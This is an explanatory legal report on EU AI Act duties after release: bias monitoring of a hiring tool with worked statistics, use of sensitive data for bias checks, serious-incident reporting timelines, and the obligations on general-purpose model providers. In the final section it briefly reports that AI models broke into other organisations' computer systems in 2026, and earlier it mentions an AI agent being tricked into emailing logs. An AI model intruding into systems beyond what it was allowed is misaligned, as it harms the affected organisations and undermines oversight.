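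The change also has drawbacks. Because the plan belongs to the technical documentation, a vendor has to write it before release. If the guidance appears only at the deadline, a vendor that launches on 2 December 2027 will get it three months before launch, when its plan should be nearly finished. Authorities will also find it harder to compare plans in different formats. The freedom to design a plan is less useful to a company that does not know where to start. One participant in the NIST workshops complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

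A good voluntary template would solve most of these problems, and small vendors will probably follow it as if it were binding. Its late date is a more serious weakness than its voluntary status. The template is probably voluntary for makers of regulated products too, since Recital 41 describes it as voluntary. But Article 72(4) still contains leftover wording under which these companies integrate their monitoring "using the template". Read literally, this could make the template compulsory for those that choose this option, which is meant to save them work.

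### What must the deployer do?

Article 26(5), as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The value of their monitoring therefore depends heavily on what the vendor writes. "Check the results regularly" gives an employer little guidance. An instruction to compare selection rates every month, separately for each type of vacancy, is specific enough for the employer to follow and an authority to check.

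Where relevant, the deployer must pass its findings to the provider. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use of the system.

Article 79(1) takes its definition of "risk" from the EU's general law on product checks, where it means, roughly, a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. For AI systems, the harm must concern health, safety or fundamental rights. A slightly uneven ranking in one month is probably not enough. But the employer does not need proof that the risk exists, only a reason to consider that it may.

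Suspending the system is difficult for an employer that receives 2,000 applications a month and no longer has enough recruiters to read them. The employer should choose a fallback in advance, such as temporary staff or a longer application period, because without one it will be tempted to explain away warnings.

The suspension rule applies when a system is used "in accordance with the instructions". An employer that ignores the instructions still breaches Article 26(1), which requires it to follow them. Banks and other financial institutions can fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

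Data protection law already supports similar checks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) expects EU institutions acting as controllers to identify and reduce risks to fairness and accuracy, and to demonstrate how they did so.

### When is a difference in selection rates a warning?

Suppose that in one month 1,600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply to the employer. The tool shortlists 320 from group A (20%) and 60 from group B (15%). The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 15/20, or 0.75.

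US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, as a rule of thumb. EU law has no such general threshold. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from the network of European equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the difficulties in discrimination cases.

The ratio shows how large the difference is, but not whether it could easily be due to chance. A standard test for this compares the difference with the variation to expect if both groups had the same underlying rate:

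- The combined selection rate is 380/2,000, or 19%.
- The standard error, which measures the normal variation in the difference, is √(0.19 × 0.81 × (1/1,600 + 1/400)), or about 0.022.
- The test value z is 0.05/0.022, or about 2.3.

If the underlying rates were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 2.3% of months. That is below the usual 5% threshold, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the employer should take the result seriously. But the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 percentage points.

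Even a gap that is not due to chance may have a cause other than the tool. Imagine that the employer is filling shop jobs, for which it shortlists 30% of applicants, and office jobs, for which it shortlists 10%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shop jobs | 240 of 800 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Office jobs | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Total | 320 of 1,600 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

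The rates are identical within each type of job. The overall gap exists only because three quarters of group B applied for the office jobs, where competition was harder. The employer should therefore compare applicants for the same kind of vacancy before attributing the gap to the tool. Equal overall rates can also hide a large gap in one type of job.

### How should the alarms be set?

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one month out of 20 on average when nothing is wrong. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the employer also tests for age, sex, disability and religion, it runs 60 tests a year and is almost certain to see a false alarm. (The chance would be about 95% if all the tests were independent.)

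The employer could use a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by twelve gives a level of about 0.42% for each test, or a z of 2.87, which reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%. However, the employer would then ignore the month in the example. The table compares four rules. Its last column is calculated assuming that the tool's true shortlisting rates are 20% for one group and 15% for the other, with the same numbers of applicants every month.

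| Alarm rule | At least one false alarm in a year | Real gap found within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly test, z above 1.96 | 46% | 95% |
| Monthly test, z above 2.87 | 5% | 60% |
| Two months in a row above 1.96, same direction | About 1% | 55% |
| One test per quarter on all three months, z above 2.50 | 5% | 94% |

The quarterly test performs well because it uses three times as much data. But the employer learns nothing from it until the quarter ends, by which time 6,000 people have applied.

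Combining two of these rules makes sense. A monthly z above 1.96 could prompt a quick internal check of the data and the mix of vacancies. With one test a month, a false alarm would trigger this check about once every 20 months, which is a small burden. A quarterly z above 2.50, or a monthly result that remains unexplained after the internal check, would go to the vendor and to the person who can suspend the tool. An obvious fault, such as the tool rejecting everyone with a foreign address, needs no statistical test.

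The plan should also set a minimum size for the gap, because with 160,000 and 40,000 applicants, a difference of only half a percentage point would give the same z of 2.3. The vendor should choose all these numbers before it sees the results, for the same reason that it has to define its test thresholds in advance. The numbers only help the vendor decide when to look more closely, and a difference that stays below them can still be unlawful.

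### Can the provider get the data it needs?

A smaller employer might receive 160 applications from group A and 40 from group B. With the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.75, but z is only 0.7, too low to trigger any sensible alarm. Ten such employers together have as many applicants as the large one. If all ten sent their totals to the vendor, it could detect a gap that none of them could reliably detect alone, as long as it accounted for differences between the employers.

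The Act gives the vendor only a limited claim to those totals. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant" and "in accordance with Article 72", but neither article specifies what the deployer must provide.

A vendor could argue that Article 26(5) is still an obligation and that Article 72 cannot work without data from customers. This argument is convincing for important findings, such as a persistent gap between two groups, but much less so for routine data, because an employer can inform a vendor of a problem without sending it monthly figures. The Omnibus strengthened the vendor's position towards its model suppliers but gave it no similar claim against its customers.

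The severity of the problem depends on the product. A vendor that hosts the tool sees the CVs and scores, but normally not whom the employer interviewed or how the people it hired performed. If the employer runs the tool on its own servers, the vendor may see nothing. The NIST report describes the same "information asymmetry" and also mentions legal obstacles, since logs may contain personal data and companies may have promised their customers not to share them.

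The best solution is a contract requiring customers to send monthly totals for each type of vacancy. Totals for large groups usually contain no personal data, so they avoid most of the GDPR problems. But if only two members of a group applied for a job, "0 of 2 shortlisted" reveals what happened to both. The vendor should combine such small numbers with those from other months.

Some customers will refuse to share data. Those that agree may be the ones that already check their results carefully, which would make the vendor's figures look too good. The vendor then has to use the "other sources" that Article 72 mentions, such as its own test CVs, interviews with recruiters and complaints. It probably does not break the law just because its customers send nothing, but a vendor that never asked them would have trouble showing that it collected data "actively".

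### Who may use sensitive data to look for bias?

Comparing selection rates requires knowing each applicant's group. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, but ethnic origin, religion and health are sensitive data, which can be used only under an exception. Article 4a of the AI Act provides one for detecting and correcting bias.

Article 4a replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. It adds deployers of these systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now use it to check the hiring tool for bias on its own applicants. The exception already applies, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to look for bias before their high-risk duties begin.

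The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply in addition to the GDPR:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
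- No "other parties" receive or access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

Invented CVs can show whether the tool treats two names differently, but not how many real applicants from each group it shortlists. An employer that needs those figures can therefore probably meet the first condition. It can calculate the monthly totals and then delete the individual answers, so it does not have to keep a permanent file of everyone's ethnic origin.

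It is slightly less clear whether the exception in Article 4a still applies to providers of high-risk systems once a system is in use. The part of Article 4a that covers them refers to the bias checks in Article 10, which concern training, validation and test data, not live results. But Article 72 requires these providers to check that their systems still comply with the technical requirements, including Article 10, so it would be strange if the exception ended when the system went into use.

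In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported a broader exception in principle but objected to the Commission's draft. Lawmakers then accepted many of the objections:

| Objection in January 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|
| The draft replaced "strictly necessary" with weaker wording | Strict necessity applies to everyone who uses the exception |
| For systems that are not high-risk, only sufficiently serious effects should justify it | The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but there is no separate test of seriousness |
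| The draft gave no examples of such systems | Recital 9 mentions tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| The word "may" left it unclear whether there was a duty to look for bias | "May" remains, but a new sentence rules out any such duty under the extended part of the exception |
| Data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing | Article 4a names no authority, though the GDPR continues to apply |

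The new sentence makes the law clearer but leaves employers with a bad incentive not to measure selection rates by ethnic origin, since the results may become evidence against them. Discrimination law still applies to an employer that never measures these rates, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove a case against it.

Even a willing employer may lack good data, because most will have to ask applicants to fill in a voluntary questionnaire, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, adds that having sensitive data does not guarantee that developers can remove the bias.

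### Can an outside auditor see the data?

A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust companies to monitor their own compliance. The usual answer is an independent audit, but Article 4a prohibits access by "other parties", a term the Act does not define.

On a strict reading, this excludes every other organisation, including an audit firm that the vendor hires. The wording supports this reading, because lawmakers avoided the GDPR's term "third party", which does not cover processors. The data protection authorities also want exceptions for sensitive data to be narrow. The other reading allows access by a processor that acts only on the vendor's instructions. Under the strict reading, a vendor could not store the data with an ordinary cloud company, which would make the exception useless for many small businesses.

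The second reading seems more practical, but it doesn't help auditors much. An auditor is not very independent if it takes the vendor's instructions on how to use the data, and if it decides this for itself, it is probably a controller, which both readings exclude.

A safer method is for the vendor's staff to run a test program written by the auditor on the vendor's computers. The auditor receives only totals, such as 320 of 1,600 and 60 of 400. The auditor still has to trust that the vendor used the complete data, but can compare the totals with the number of applications in the logs. The auditor could also send in invented CVs or recruit volunteers who give explicit consent, which is a separate exception under the GDPR. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical applicants, so their data would supplement the vendor's data but could not replace it.

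The same ban affects the employer and the vendor. If the employer collects applicants' ethnic origin under Article 4a, it should not simply send the answers to the vendor. It can ask the vendor for the scores, calculate the rates itself and send back the totals.

### How do organisations monitor AI in practice?

Recent research suggests that many organisations are not ready to monitor their systems in use. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70% of whom had encountered problems with systems in use. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still relied on manual checks because the automated tools were too complex or did not suit their purpose. They also reported trouble setting alert thresholds and alert fatigue, where people stop reacting because there are too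 many warnings. They wanted better support for monitoring fairness, among other things.

The survey is only a rough guide to EU companies. The team recruited 63 participants mainly through social media and direct messages, and 28 through a paid online panel. More than three quarters of the participants lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring.

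There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from industry material and vendors' own claims. A vendor that buys a monitoring product should therefore test it first, for instance by feeding it old data with an artificial gap between two groups and checking whether it raises an alarm.

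The review also found that tools can observe systems and detect problems automatically fairly well, but people still do much of the work of configuring the monitors, investigating alerts and deciding what to do. No source covered an entire system, from the incoming data to the final decision. That matters for the hiring tool because a gap could come from the way software reads the CVs, the model or the recruiters.

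The NIST report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It sorts the results into six types of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards, performance baselines and qualified staff, and some said that companies avoid monitoring because of its cost. Compliance monitoring made up a relatively small share of both the discussions and the literature.

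The workshops collected expert opinions and did not measure how many organisations have each problem, but three studies with different methods all found difficulties with setting up monitors. The late date for the EU guidance therefore seems more of a problem, because companies seem to need practical help with the decisions that Article 72 leaves to them.

### What happens after a finding?

Suppose the employer sees the gap between groups A and B in March 2028. Its internal check shows that the gap also exists among applicants for the same jobs, and April's results look similar. By now the employer has to tell the vendor. It probably also has reason to consider that the tool presents a risk, in which case it must inform the authority and suspend use of the tool.

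If the vendor has reason to consider that the tool does not comply with the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the vendor to immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. For an online service, withdrawal means that the vendor stops supplying the tool to new customers, and a recall can mean disabling it for existing ones. The vendor must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, so the other employers should hear about the problem too.

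If the tool presents a risk, the vendor must immediately investigate the causes with the employer that reported it and inform the market surveillance authorities. The vendor might find that the tool gives too little weight to foreign degrees, which are more common in group B. Retraining and testing a new version could take two months. "Immediately" cannot mean that the repair must be finished on the first day, but the vendor cannot leave the faulty ranking in use until the new version is ready. It could return to an earlier version without the fault or switch off the ranking. The gap may also count as a serious incident, which has separate reporting deadlines.

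Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority must also evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. Where fundamental rights are at stake, it must involve the bodies that protect them. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets. For the hiring tool, that period can be at most 15 working days, so a vendor that needs two months to repair the tool will have to take it out of use in the meantime.

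The correction must cover every affected system the company has supplied in the EU, even if only one employer complained. If the company does not act adequately in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

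These powers formally started on 2 August 2026, according to the *Article 79* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act. Until the high-risk duties begin, an authority can evaluate a hiring tool under Article 79, but there are few requirements the tool could breach. Article 82 sets out a separate procedure for systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

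## When must a failure be reported, and to whom?

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to an authority within days. Like the monitoring duties, this duty will probably take practical effect for the CV-screening tool on 2 December 2027. If the same incident exposes personal data or involves a security flaw, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, can require further reports to other authorities.

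### What is a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

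The Act leaves "incident", "indirectly" and "serious" undefined, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the resulting confusion. The best available help is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December 2026. The draft contains many placeholders, and one sentence on when to involve outside assessors is unfinished. It also predates the Omnibus, so it does not cover the new rule on reporting to the AI Office.

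The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but one of its own examples is a lending model that leads to discrimination because it uses postcode as an input. The examples are a better guide here than the definition. Under the definition alone, a provider could argue that a tool designed to mark down applicants from certain postcodes has had no incident when it does so. Providers would then have to report accidental discrimination but not discrimination they had built in.

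"Indirectly" covers cases where a person acts between the system's error and the harm. Under the draft, the test is whether the harm would have happened without the error. If the tool discards qualified women and the employer interviews only the remaining applicants, the tool indirectly caused the discrimination, even though a recruiter chose whom to invite. Without this word, a provider could avoid most reports by leaving the last step to a human. The draft excludes harm from uses the provider could not reasonably foresee.

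The thresholds for serious harm differ widely:

- **Health.** A longer stay in hospital can be enough. If a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack last and the patient needs an extra week in hospital, the provider probably has to report it.
- **Property.** The damage must leave the property unusable for its purpose and should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A fault that stops a €60,000 lift and costs €5,000 to repair would qualify, but a €2,000 scratch would not.
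- **Infrastructure.** The disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. A six-hour power cut would normally fall outside the definition, unless it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace.

### Why is a breach of fundamental-rights law the hardest case?

The part of the "serious incident" definition that covers fundamental rights does not require the breach to be serious. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, so if the hiring tool emailed one applicant's score to another, that one email could count as a serious incident. The Commission's draft avoids this result by requiring a significant interference with rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

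Requiring a significant interference is reasonable because the term being defined is "serious incident". The large-scale requirement is harder to defend because it has no basis in the text. One death is enough to require a report, so it is not obvious why discrimination must affect many people. The draft is also somewhat inconsistent, since its example of indirect harm is one person being refused a loan. A provider that finds a grave violation affecting only three people would be wise to report it.

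An infringement is also harder to recognise than a death or a broken lift because it is a legal conclusion. EU employment law allows some age-based differences in treatment if they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The vendor can see that its tool rejects older applicants, but it may not know the employer's reasons, and a court might take years to rule on them. The Commission describes the duty as an early warning system, which would not work if providers could wait for a judgment. It makes more sense for providers to report once an infringement is likely and to state which facts are still uncertain.

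### What starts the clock?

In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within these limits, counted from awareness of the incident:

- **15 days** in general
- **10 days** if a person has died, and immediately once the provider suspects that the system caused the death
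- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement"

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. According to the draft, the breach must also be a serious incident. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches listed in some summaries, such as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, belongs to the separate regime for general-purpose models.

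These limits are maximums. A vendor that confirms on day three that its tool caused the harm cannot wait until day 15. If it does not have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

Under Article 26(5), an employer that deploys an AI system and identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer must take over the provider's duties under Article 73.

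It is less clear whether the employer's knowledge also starts the vendor's time limit. The limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If an employer discovers an incident on 1 March but tells the vendor only on 12 March, the vendor might have either four days left or the full 15. The full 15 seems right, because Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for a deployer that files a report itself, so the deployer's awareness probably matters only when the deployer has to report. Still, the draft is ambiguous, and a cautious vendor will count from the earlier date and require its customers by contract to report problems within a day.

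Neither the Act nor the draft defines awareness. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines on breaches, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. By that standard, one applicant's complaint about the hiring tool would probably not start the reporting period, but a confirmed gap in selection rates would. A vendor should not be able to delay awareness by leaving complaints unread.

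### Can the provider repair the system before it reports?

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the rule does not require their permission.

Read literally, the rule covers investigations but not repairs. The Commission's draft extends it to any change that could hinder the authority's assessment, including software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data and modified logs. This seems sensible, since a repair can destroy evidence as easily as an investigation can.

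But Article 20 also requires the vendor to correct a non-compliant tool immediately. The vendor can comply with both rules by switching off the ranking, saving a copy of the faulty version with its settings and logs, and sending an incomplete first report the same day. Then it can start the repair. It must also stop the automatic deletion of the relevant logs, because the six-month retention period could otherwise end during the investigation.

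### Which authority receives the report?

The provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

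Since the Omnibus, some reports have gone to the AI Office instead under Article 75(1a). These concern high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own language model reports to the AI Office. The vendor in the example uses another company's model, so it reports to the national authority.

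The AI Office then has to inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. Suppose a US company with a representative in Ireland supplies a Spanish employer with a tool that discriminates against job applicants in Spain. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Spanish one. The employer has its own duty to inform the authorities, so the Spanish authority should still find out if the employer notices the problem.

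Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. The same limit applies to medical devices. A manufacturer whose AI diagnostic device misses a tumour reports this under medical device law, but may also need to report under the AI Act if the device misses tumours far more often in one ethnic group.

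The draft seems to apply this exception too broadly. It treats all AI systems for critical infrastructure as covered because the operators of power grids and waterworks already report disruptions under EU security laws. But Article 73(9) refers to providers subject to such laws, and a software company that sells a control system to a grid operator may not be subject to them. If the draft were right, the two-day limit for disruptions of critical infrastructure would hardly ever apply. A software company in this position should therefore check its own reporting duties before relying on the exception.

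### How do the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act differ?

The GDPR requires notification of personal data breaches, meaning security breaches that lead to, for example, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An unfair ranking is not such a breach, however many people it affects. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security problems in "products with digital elements", such as installed software and connected devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

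| Duty | What triggers it | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 73 | Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority or AI Office | Immediately; at most 15, 10 or 2 days after awareness |
| GDPR, 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller to the data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of awareness |
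| GDPR, 34 | Personal data breach likely to cause a high risk to people | Controller to the people affected | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | Early warning in 24 hours and full notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for severe incidents |

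The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover purely online services, but it does cover online functions that an installed product needs. Its reporting duties also apply to products already on the market. A vendor may therefore have to report an exploited security flaw in an old tool, even if Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts the tool from Article 73.

### Will the GDPR rules change?

The Commission has proposed loosening the duty to report breaches to data protection authorities. At present, the controller must notify the authority unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk, which Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls a relatively low bar. Under the proposal, controllers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. The deadline would rise from 72 to 96 hours, and controllers would report through a single EU entry point,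 according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026. In June the EDPB adopted a common notification template for consultation, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

The single entry point is more controversial. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the idea as "report once, share many". France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden object in a joint paper, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that an EU-level portal would only add complexity by disrupting how national authorities process notifications. A working document of the Council of the EU mentions a proposed national entry point. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE instead asks, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come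 next now* (2026), for one EU portal and one template that would also cover the AI Act.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The 72-hour rule and the lower threshold remain in force until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

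### An example with dates

Suppose the vendor launched its tool in January 2028. It hosts the tool for the employer and supplies a small program that the employer installs to transfer CVs. Suppose also that the GDPR's breach rules have not changed.

On Monday 4 September 2028 at 10:00, the employer confirms a problem that began with an update in June. The tool has shortlisted three of 600 applicants over 55 (0.5%) and 297 of 5,400 younger ones (5.5%). The gap exists within every type of job, and the employer can find no lawful reason for it. The employer stops using the tool and informs the vendor on Tuesday at 9:00.

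On Wednesday 6 September at 14:00, the vendor discovers that an attacker has used a flaw in the installed program to copy 12,000 log records and the list that links their codes to names. It tells the employer at 18:00 and releases a security update on 11 September.

| Latest date | Who reports to whom | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 September, 10:00 (the draft's 24 hours) | Employer to the vendor, then to the market surveillance authority | The selection rates, when the problem began and which vacancies it affected |
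| Thursday 7 September, 14:00 | Vendor to the CSIRT and ENISA: early warning | The exploited flaw and the countries where the program is available |
| Saturday 9 September, 14:00 | Vendor to the CSIRT and ENISA: full notification | The product, the general nature of the flaw and attack, and protective measures |
| Saturday 9 September, 18:00 | Employer to the data protection authority | The type of breach, the approximate number of people and records, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken |
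| Without undue delay | Employer to the applicants in the leaked logs | The breach, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken, in plain language |
| Wednesday 20 September | Vendor to the market surveillance authority | Its own details, the system and version, the incident, the probable cause and any corrective action |
| Monday 25 September | Vendor to the CSIRT and ENISA: final report | The flaw's severity and impact, any information on the attacker, and the update |

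The vendor has until 20 September only if it needs that long to establish a probable link. If it reproduces the problem with test CVs on 8 September, it must report immediately. If the deadline runs from when the employer became aware, the final date is 19 September. The deadline could be 7 September if the tool is rejecting older people in several member states, because this may be a widespread infringement. The vendor would then have to send an incomplete report before finishing its tests.

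The 72 hours for notifying the data protection authority include the weekend. They start when the vendor informs the employer, because the authorities' guidelines treat a controller as aware once its processor tells it. The vendor, as processor, must notify the employer without undue delay but has no fixed deadline in hours. If it counts as a controller for the logs that the AI Act requires it to keep, it must also notify the authority itself by 14:00 on Saturday.

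The employer should probably tell the applicants about the leak, because the records show named people's scores and employment gaps. If the attacker had copied only coded records and not the list of names, the risk might have been low enough to make this unnecessary.

It is debatable whether the leak is also a serious incident under the AI Act. It affects many people's right to data protection, but the attacker exploited an ordinary flaw in a transfer program, which is arguably not a malfunction of the AI system. If someone had tricked an AI agent into emailing the logs, the case for reporting it would be much stronger. The Commission acknowledges the overlap with the GDPR in its draft but leaves the details to later guidance.

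The applicants in the leaked logs receive a message, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the 597 rejected older applicants what happened. Many of them may find out only from an authority, the employer or the press.

### Should near misses count?

If a recruiter instead notices the fault on the first day, ignores the ranking and reads every application, no older applicant loses a chance, so there is no serious incident. Article 3(49) requires the harm to have happened. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the duty too broadly, as covering harm that a system "may cause". The words "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73 refer to the link between the system and the harm.

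The authority may still hear about some near misses. If the tool presents a risk, Articles 20 and 26(5) require the vendor and the employer to inform the authority, but set no deadline in days. The authority might never learn of a fault that the vendor finds and repairs before anyone uses the ranking.

One reason to include near misses is that often only luck separates them from serious incidents. The same update might reach another employer whose recruiters do not check the ranking. Near misses are also probably more common than serious harm, so an authority that receives reports of them could notice a pattern earlier. Other EU laws already cover potential harm. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, a significant incident includes one that is "capable of causing" severe disruption, and the GDPR requires notification of a breach even if no one has yet misused the data.

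For general-purpose models, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office in 2026 was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The main objection to a broad duty to report near misses is the number of reports. A vendor with 50 customers of the employer's size ranks 100,000 applications a month. If recruiters corrected a clear error in 1% of them, this vendor alone could have 1,000 near misses a month to report. In 2026, many national authorities were not ready to receive even reports of serious incidents. A broad duty could also discourage testing, because vendors that looked harder for faults would have more to report.

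A voluntary system would avoid some of these problems. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976, and pilots who report unintentional mistakes receive some protection from penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and whether a regulator should run the system. Who runs it matters because a vendor may hesitate to describe its mistakes to an authority that can order it to withdraw its product.

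The GDPR offers another model, in which controllers must document every personal data breach, including those they need not notify, so that the authority can check their decisions later. A similar register for AI near misses could be limited to faults that would have caused a serious incident without human intervention or luck. Keeping the register would take much less work than reporting each near miss, and an authority investigating a serious incident could see whether the provider had received earlier warnings. But authorities would not learn of a fault shared by several vendors until they asked for the registers, so a voluntary reporting channel would still be useful.

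## What must providers of the most capable general-purpose models do after release?

The vendor of the CV-screening tool may have built it on another company's language model. If that model is among the most capable, its provider has its own testing, monitoring and reporting duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They were first seriously tested that summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems.

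### What does Article 55 require?

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely through the products built on a model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider has four duties:

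- **Evaluate the model** with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.
- **Assess and reduce systemic risks** that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- **Track, document and report serious incidents** and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, "without undue delay".
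- **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 is the only article of the Act that names adversarial testing as a duty. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool, for example, has to test it but can choose other methods. Article 55 does not specify how often a provider must repeat the tests or how many days "undue delay" allows. Most providers look for these details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments.

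### Who has signed the Code, and what must the others show?

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign.

A company that does not sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code and explaining the differences. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office similarly expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. In practice, the Code is therefore a benchmark even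 for companies that have not signed it, such as Meta.

Signing the Code and following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the Act. The main advantage of signing is that the provider knows in advance what the AI Office will look for.

### How does the risk framework work?

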